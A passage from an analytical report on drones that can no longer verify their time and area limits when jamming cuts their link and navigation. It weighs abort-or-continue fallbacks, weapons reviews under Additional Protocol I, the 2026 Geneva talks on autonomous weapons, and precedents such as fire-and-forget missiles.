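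US policy may rely more on human supervision in future. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. Under the revision, systems in which a human initiates actions would give way to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

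When the link fails, a weapon that needs a person to initiate the attack cannot start a new one, but a weapon that a person only monitors can, and nobody can stop that attack. The directive update that the White House ordered in June 2026 would be an obvious place to restore an explicit rule.

### Abort or continue

If a weapon aborts whenever it cannot verify that it is within its operating limits, the enemy can defeat it by jamming alone.

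If the weapon continues instead, jamming no longer stops the attack, but the weapon's limits apply only when it is not being jammed. An operator with a working link could often check the limits himself then. The self-check would stop working under jamming, when the weapon depends on it most because the operator may have lost the link.

Suppose jamming leaves the monitor unable to tell whether the weapon is within its limits in half of all attacks. The force loses half its attacks if it always aborts in these cases, or carries out half of them without a complete check if it always continues. If the enemy increases the share to 90 percent, both figures rise to 90 percent. The choice of fallback doesn't change how many attacks the enemy can affect, only whether those attacks are aborted or carried out without a complete check.

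The Department of Defense's definition of failure describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It rejects the most cautious policy, which is to seek the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The definition leaves open what level is acceptable and who decides it for a particular flight.

A designer can make the dilemma smaller by treating each limit separately. Losing the control link does not affect the weapon's clock and need not affect its position estimate. A drone that has lost only its link could continue against an approved target as long as it can confirm both its time and area limits, and abort otherwise. To force an abort, the enemy would then have to jam satellite navigation as well, and keep jamming until the error bound on the drone's position reached the edge of the permitted area. But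 this does not help with civilians near the target, because the weapon could not confirm their absence even without jamming.

### A worked decision

The better choice depends on how likely the weapon is to be outside its limits and how much harm it would do there. Let p be the probability that it is really outside when the monitor cannot tell. Assume that an attack inside the limits is worth 10 units, and that an attack outside them achieves nothing and causes harm H. Aborting costs 2 units, which cover the lost munition and the danger to people below. The advantage of continuing over aborting is then

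(1 − p) × 10 − p × H + 2 = 12 − p × (10 + H)

A positive result in the table favours continuing and a negative one favours aborting. The last column gives the value of p at which the result is zero.

| Harm if the weapon is outside | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (open farmland) | +11.7 | +10.5 | +6 | −3 | 40% |
| 100 (a road with some traffic) | +10.9 | +6.5 | −10 | −43 | 11% |
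| 1,000 (a town) | +1.9 | −38.5 | −190 | −493 | 1.2% |

No single fallback is best in every row. Over farmland, continuing is better even if the chance that the weapon is outside its limits is one in three, but near a town, a chance of one in 50 is too high to continue.

The weapon cannot measure p. In the earlier example of a monitor under contested conditions, 3.4 percent of the flights without an alarm were outside their limits, or 17 percent if the monitor detected fewer failures than in its tests. On the road, continuing is the better choice at 3.4 percent and aborting is better at 17 percent. The sensor readings could be identical in both cases, so people would have to distinguish them using what they know about the enemy and the season.

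The loss from aborting also varies. If the weapon would come down in the town, the loss might be 50 units instead of 2, and the break-even value in the last row would rise from 1.2 to 5.9 percent. That would be a reason to look for another fallback, such as flying to open ground first, before accepting a more dangerous attack.

The units are arbitrary, and no agreed scale exists for comparing a destroyed truck with dead civilians. A high military value cannot justify an attack that the law prohibits. The calculation also treats each attack separately, although an enemy who learns that jamming always causes an abort will probably jam more. It is useful for making planners state their assumptions before launch.

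The Department of Defense observes in its test guidebook that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A fallback fixed at the factory is an example, because it applies the same assumptions about p and H to every mission. A commander who could choose the fallback before each flight would at least know whether the weapon would be over farmland or a town, but would also need to know how each fallback had performed in tests under jamming.

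### Limits that need no outside signal

Designers can avoid part of the dilemma by using limits that interference cannot remove. A timer can end the attack after a fixed period. Limited fuel or battery charge does the same less precisely, since consumption varies with wind and temperature. But running out of fuel does not make the warhead safe, so a weapon that relies on a fuel limit also needs a fuze that disarms.

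An arming window allows the warhead to explode only during a certain part of the flight. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h, the wind may add or subtract 18 km/h, and the window runs from 12 to 16 minutes after launch. On a straight outward course, the drone will have flown at least 16.4 km when the window opens and at most 31.5 km when it closes. The window protects the launch crew and nearby troops without any satellite signal, but only while the drone holds its heading. If a navigation fault makes the drone turn back, it could be above them when the warhead arms.

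A stricter method is to launch the weapon only where every place it could reach is acceptable. The monitor then does not need the weapon's position. However, the area the weapon could reach grows with the square of the flight time. In 15 minutes, the same drone could reach any point within 29.5 km, an area of about 2,700 square kilometres, which is slightly larger than Luxembourg. An acceptable area of that size might exist at sea or in a desert, but is very unlikely in eastern Ukraine.

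The method is much more practical for the last minute of an attack. A drone at 60 km/h can travel 1 km in that time, so it can only reach a circle of about 3 square kilometres, and the operator may have seen most of that area on his video. A timer that starts at target lock and disarms the warhead after a minute would keep any explosion inside the circle, apart from the effects of wind and the spread of fragments. It would also stop the drone from following a truck for long, but some attacks would end just short of a fast target.

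In each case, the designers replace a limit that the weapon cannot check under jamming with a stricter one that it can. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same approach in civil machines. A car that cannot measure whether rain has reached the permitted maximum can use its wipers' switch to the fast setting as the limit, provided that this happens in lighter rain than the maximum. A drone approved for winds of up to 15 km/h can work to a limit of 12 km/h. The stricter limits rule out some missions that would have been safe.

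No timer can detect civilians who arrive after launch, but it can limit how long they have to arrive. Suppose civilians come to a certain stretch of road at random, on average once every two hours. The probability that somebody arrives within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/120)

This is 0.8 percent after one minute, 12 percent after 15 minutes and 28 percent after 40. If the arrival of civilians were the only way the weapon could leave its operating envelope, these values could be used as p in the decision table. Continuing would then be the better choice on the road for about 14 minutes after the last human check. If the possible harm were as great as in the town, it would be the better choice for less than 90 seconds.

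The average of two hours would have to come from earlier surveillance, and it could be badly wrong on a market day or during an evacuation. A timer also cannot detect a person who is already there but out of sight, or a crew that climbs out of its vehicle to surrender, which may take only ten seconds.

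## What the law asks of a weapon that cannot verify its limits

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces may fight, places its duties on states, commanders and operators. It does not require a weapon to check its own limits. But the people who use the weapon must find out certain facts before an attack and act on certain facts they learn during it, and jamming can prevent them from doing either.

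Articles 36, 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I are the most directly relevant to a weapon that cannot verify its limits. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, while the United States and Türkiye are not. Customary law imposes similar rules on attacks by any state, though states disagree about the details.

### Article 36: reviewing the weapon

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The duty falls on the state, usually long before any particular launch, and does not require a check in flight.

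How much jamming reviewers have to consider depends on how they expect the weapon to be used. According to a 1987 commentary on the protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, reviewers should judge the weapon's normal use as they anticipate it at the time of the review. An army that buys a drone for the front line in 2026 can hardly expect undisturbed satellite navigation. If its reviewers rely on test flights without jamming, they leave out the use the army is buying the drone for.

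Article 36 does not address jamming that gets worse after a weapon's review. By then the weapon is no longer new, so the text gives no clear reason to review it again. Reviewers can prepare for worse jamming by attaching conditions to their approval. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Mexico argued that reviews are needed to identify in advance the conditions for lawful use, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. One condition might be that the weapon may attack only within ten minutes of its last reliable position fix. This would require a check in flight, which Article 36 itself does not, and commanders and software developers would have to implement it.

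### Article 51(4): weapons that nobody can aim or limit

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects he cannot limit as the protocol requires. A commander has to judge before launch, from what he knows then, whether an attack would be indiscriminate. If he knows that jamming covers the weapon's route, he has to allow for the navigation error it will cause.

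The ICRC's commentary gives the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War as an example of a missile too inaccurate to aim at a particular objective. In 2007, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reached a similar conclusion about the Orkan rockets that Croatian Serb forces had fired at Zagreb in 1995. Fired from that distance, which was near its maximum range, an Orkan could land about 1 km from its aim point. Dead reckoning with the accelerometer in the earlier example accumulates the same error in seven and a half minutes.

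This does not make 1 km a legal threshold. The Orkans carried cluster warheads and landed in a crowded city. In another case, the tribunal's trial judges assessed shelling by whether the shells landed within 200 metres of a lawful target, but the appeals chamber rejected that standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not justified it. A drone that has drifted 1 km may still find the right tank with its camera, which a V-2 could not do. The drift matters most if the weapon attacks coordinates, or if only the area limit keeps it away from civilians.

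### Article 57: precautions before and during the attack

Most of Article 57 also applies before launch. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Two other duties continue to apply after launch. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians during their operations. Under paragraph 2(b), they must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This is the closest the protocol comes to requiring a check in flight, but the paragraph does not expressly require anyone to keep collecting information. An operator whose screen goes blank receives no further information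 that could trigger the duty to cancel or suspend.

The case is harder when the operator still has video but can no longer send commands, and sees civilians approach the target. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to do so. Under that interpretation, the operator does not break the rule by failing to cancel.

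A commander must still choose suitable means before launch, so an army cannot escape its legal duties by choosing weapons that nobody can call off. If he expects jamming and has a fibre-optic drone that could reach the same target, he has to consider using it. He must do only what is "feasible", which the UK and several other states take to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A unit that has run out of fibre-optic drones may therefore use what it has, as long as the attack meets the other rules.

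The wording also leaves a gap when a monitor returns "cannot tell", because that result does not make it apparent that the attack is unlawful. Other articles partly fill the gap when the doubt is about the target. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or other normally civilian object is not in military use. No similar presumption applies to the weapon's position. If a drone may have left its permitted area, the legal significance depends on whom it could harm there.

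### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other arms. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report that contains elements for a possible future instrument. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report does not itself create legal obligations.

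The text changed considerably in the last days of the UN talks. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened provisions that had wide support. The final version affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

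Those terms matter for a jammed weapon, and the states had debated them earlier in the week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records Pakistan's argument for keeping them. Pakistan said that a person can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if they can predict how the weapon will behave, and that this judgement means little unless the weapon behaves the same way each time. Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms or explained how to apply them.

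GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, contains specific limits on duration, area and deactivation. The table shows whether a weapon could comply with the draft under jamming. The adopted report may word these clauses differently.

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Can a weapon comply without a control link? | Can it comply without satellite navigation? |
|---|---|---|
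| No use if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes, if tests have established what it does after losing the link | Yes, if tests have established how far it can drift and the surroundings allow for that |
| Limits on duration | Yes | Yes, with its own clock |
| Limits on geographical scope, and a defined perimeter | Yes | Only until the error bound reaches the boundary, unless another source corrects the position |
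| Timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in way to self-destruct, deactivate or neutralise itself | Only with the built-in mechanism | Yes, though it may come down in the wrong place |
| No significant change to its mission parameters without human intervention | Yes | Yes |

Because the deactivation clause says "and/or", a designer could comply by fitting only a timer, so the clause does not guarantee that a person can stop the attack. A designer could also comply by fitting only a remote switch, which jamming would disable.

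The clause on mission parameters bars a drone from widening its own search area when jamming makes its position uncertain, because a person set that limit. The drone may search a larger area if the commander approved it for that case before launch.

The clause on effects is the most demanding, because the draft applies it "in the circumstances of their use". Jamming is one of those circumstances, so a weapon could meet the clause over open water and fail it near a town. Anticipating the effects is also not enough to meet the requirement. Even if an engineer can calculate that a drone will drift by up to 3 km in 13 minutes, somebody still has to ensure that the drift does not endanger civilians.

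The United States called this clause unclear and said it duplicated another paragraph. It could accept the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but not a new prohibition on top of the existing ones. The ICRC supported the clause in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), arguing that the clause and the requirement for predictability together put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The predictability requirement did not survive, but the paragraph probably did in some form, since a later United Nations transcript shows Türkiye still listing it among the "must" provisions a few hours before the adoption.

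Anews reports that on 21 November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

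### How the law classifies target lock

The December draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. With target lock, a person selects the target, so the drone seems to fall outside the definition.

A statement the chair made in the same United Nations session, shortly before the adoption, supports this reading. He put on record that the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, the definition still covers the system. A truck that an operator has marked on his screen is more specific than a formation. The Pentagon's directive would probably lead to the same result.

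However, the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system is *capable* of doing, whatever its designers intended. A drone with both target lock and a search mode would therefore meet the definition even if its operators only used the lock. A software update alone could bring thousands of drones under the definition. The system that the pilot Mex described, which may pick between two neighbouring cars, is a borderline case.

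The classification would matter mainly for the extra limits in a future instrument, such as those on duration and perimeter. Those limits might not cover a drone with only target lock, even though it can fly for a minute with no one able to stop it. Articles 36, 51 and 57 apply to the drone however it is classified.

### Three views on limits that a weapon can't verify

In the September debates, states mostly discussed autonomous weapons in general. None appears to have said what should happen if jamming stops a weapon from verifying its limits. Their general statements partly support three answers.

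**Limits set before launch are enough.** Türkiye comes closest to this view. It said that human judgement does not require constant direct control in every phase, and it accepted autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It did not say whether those parameters remain sufficient once the weapon cannot check that it is within them. The best argument for the view is that the law judges commanders by what they could know when they decided. Every shell and bullet leaves its user's control at some point. If a commander has chosen a lawful target, a short operating time and an area without civilians, he has made the judgement that the law requires, and later jamming does not make it wrong. A duty to stop at every loss of signal would also let the enemy end attacks by jamming.

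**Approval should lapse when the weapon can no longer verify the limits.** No state or organisation appears to have proposed this as a rule of international law. The closest official policy is the Pentagon directive's requirement to break off or ask the operator, which does not expressly cover this case. Suppose lawyers approved a drone for use near a town only because it would stay inside a box to the east. Once the drone cannot establish that it is in the box, the reason for the approval no longer supports the attack. Civil aviation applies the same logic when the error bound on an aircraft's position grows too large.

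This view is incomplete without a list of the limits it covers. A drone can never verify that no civilians are present, so a rule that covered every limit would withdraw approval at launch. The natural candidates for the list are time, area and continued tracking of the approved target.

**The weapon is too unpredictable to use where jamming is expected.** The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and repeated this after the Review Conference. Since 2021 it has described these as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It does not appear to have said that every weapon with unverifiable limits meets that description. The case for applying it here is that commanders can expect jamming near a front line, and a commander who cannot say what the weapon will do when jammed cannot make the judgement that Articles 51 and 57 require before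 launch. A fallback does not solve this if it also depends on the position data the weapon has lost.

The main objection is that a weapon's effects can be predictable even when it cannot verify its limits. If a drone with a fifteen-minute battery is 100 km from shore over an empty sea, its user can be confident that it will not hit a house, even if the drone cannot determine its position.

### The comparison with fire-and-forget missiles

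People who think limits set before launch are enough can point to missiles that guide themselves after firing. Armies have used such missiles for decades without a link to call them off, and states have generally accepted them as lawful. How far this precedent extends depends on the flight time, the area and who chose the target.

| Weapon | Time between the last human check and impact | Area involved | Who chose the object |
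|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin anti-tank missile fired from 2 km | About 15 seconds | The vehicle can move 250 m at 60 km/h | The soldier who locked onto it |
| Early Exocet anti-ship missile fired from 40 km | Just over two minutes | The ship can move 2 km at 30 knots | The crew chose a radar contact, then the missile's seeker locked onto what it found there |
| Target-locked drone released from 1 km | One minute | The truck can move 1 km at 60 km/h | The operator |
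| Drone searching at 100 km/h with a view 1 km wide | Up to an hour | It can search 100 square kilometres | The software, from a list of types |

The target-locked drone fits the precedent fairly well. A person has chosen its target, and its minute of flight is four times as long as the Javelin's but shorter than the Exocet's. The surroundings are less favourable, because a truck on a road is more likely to pass civilians than a warship at sea is.

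Even at sea, a missile can hit a target that nobody chose. In May 1982, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets at the British fleet off the Falkland Islands. By the usual account, a frigate's decoys drew the missiles away, and they then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship loaded with military supplies. This is an early example of a countermeasure diverting a missile to another target while the missile still worked as designed. The same diversion among neutral ships could have killed civilians.

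A long flight does not by itself rule out the comparison. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Tomahawk cruise missiles flew for up to about an hour without a link to their operators. Planners had given each missile a fixed target, such as a building, that would not move during the flight. Civilians could still enter or leave the area, so the planners' information about them became less reliable over time, as it would for a drone.

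Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a precedent for a long search. It can circle for hours and dive onto a radar that starts transmitting. It looks for a military radar's signal, and few civilian objects emit anything similar. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that are military only because of their use. Its example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. Unlike a military radar, a bus or a pickup truck can lose its military character within an hour. The July 2026 draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked the group to restore that limit.

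The comparison is therefore weakest for a drone that spends an hour looking for trucks and minivans. The operator's information has time to go out of date, the search covers many roads, and the software chooses among vehicles whose status can change.

### A drone seconds from impact and a drone on an hour's search

Suppose an operator locked a drone onto a supply truck 50 seconds ago. Jamming then cut the control link and satellite navigation, and the drone is now five seconds from impact.

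If limits set before launch are enough, the attack may continue, provided that the operator had good grounds for choosing the truck and its surroundings when he activated the lock. The result is much the same if approval lapses once the weapon can no longer verify its limits. After a minute of dead reckoning, the accelerometer in the earlier example has added an error of only 18 m, so a drone with an area check can still complete it unless it is very close to the boundary. A lock module without an area check has nothing to verify, so reviewers would have to rule it out or treat the short flight as a substitute for the boundary.

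Someone who objects to unpredictable weapons would want to know how often the tracker jumps to another object in smoke or at close range. If tests under jamming show that this is rare, the drone's effects are about as predictable as a missile's. Without such tests, the short distance still confines the damage to a small area, but it is uncertain what the drone will hit there.

At this point the drone is 83 metres from the truck, flying at 60 km/h, and it will come down nearby whatever the software does. Breaking off the attack would therefore achieve little unless the drone can disarm its warhead.

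Now suppose that a drone has an hour to search a district for supply trucks and loses both its control link and satellite navigation as it begins. A commander who relies on limits set before launch has to be confident about the whole district for the whole hour. With the arrival rate from the earlier example, one group of civilians every two hours on a given stretch of road, the chance that somebody arrives within the hour is

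1 − e^(−60/120) = 39 percent

That is for a single stretch, and a search of 100 square kilometres would cross many. The commander's limits could be enough in a zone civilians cannot enter, or for a target such as a warship far out at sea, but they are very unlikely to be enough for trucks in an inhabited district.

If approval to attack ends when the drone can no longer verify its limits, a drone that starts 3 km inside its boundary may attack for about 13 minutes. For the remaining 47 minutes, it needs a reliable position from map matching or must carry out its fallback. The drawback of this rule is that the enemy can impose these restrictions by jamming. If the map matching and target recognition both have unknown failure rates under those conditions, the drone may well also be too unpredictable to launch at all.

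The three views therefore lead to similar results for the locked drone, given suitable tests, but to very different ones for the searching drone. Article 57 better supports letting approval lapse during the longer search. A commander must take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon, and a limit that ends the search when the drone's position becomes unreliable is often feasible, because it needs only a clock and a calculation made before launch. In an empty area this precaution would add little, and the law probably does not require it.

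### What a reviewer could demand

A reviewer can make an approval more useful without settling the dispute. He can start by demanding tests in which the weapon loses its control link, satellite navigation and clear camera view, first one at a time and then together. These tests would include a slow false drift in the satellite signal. To show with 95 percent confidence that the weapon leaves its limits in fewer than 1 percent of such flights, testers need about 300 independent flights in which it stays within them. That is affordable for a cheap drone but very expensive for a large one, so testers will do much of this work in simulators.

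The diplomats disagreed about how realistic the tests should be. The ICRC called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said the group had changed its wording so that testing would mean simulations, because it did not want battlefields to become testing grounds. Real jamming on a closed range, as at the event in Norway where the phone experiments took place, would meet both concerns.

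The reviewer can also ask how long each check remains valid after the last good measurement. For the simplified accelerometer, the answer for the area limit is

valid time = √(2 × distance to the boundary ÷ accelerometer error)

The table applies this formula and the civilian arrival rate to the earlier examples.

| Check | Accepted risk or distance | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit, on the weapon's own clock | Any ordinary flight | The whole flight |
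| Area limit | 3 km from the boundary | 13 minutes |
| Area limit | 500 m from the boundary | 5 minutes |
| Operator saw no civilians on the road | 5 percent chance that some have arrived | 6 minutes |
| Operator saw no civilians on the road | 1 percent chance that some have arrived | 72 seconds |

The shortest time in a mission sets the limit for the attack. With these figures, a drone 3 km inside its boundary would have to strike within 72 seconds if the commander accepted only a 1 percent risk, although its area check would still work for another 11 minutes. A single navigation figure on a data sheet would not show this difference. The times also depend on assumptions about the sensor and the road. The approval should state these assumptions so that a commander can recognise when they no longer hold.

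The developers must also specify what the weapon does when each time limit runs out. "Safe mode" is too vague. The approval should state whether the drone disarms, where it will probably come down, and whether the fallback worked in the same jamming tests. It should also name who may change the fallback before a flight.

All of this evidence applies to only one version of the software. The GGE on LAWS draft called for a new review after modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or that change its expected effects. Pakistan said this matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. In Ukraine, developers retrain models to recognise new decoys, and a full review of every update would take longer than the update stays useful. As a practical compromise, each new version could have to pass a fixed set of recorded and simulated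 flights under jamming, with a full review if any of the stated times gets shorter or a new target type appears.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether reviewers have made such demands. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and the December draft only encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets.
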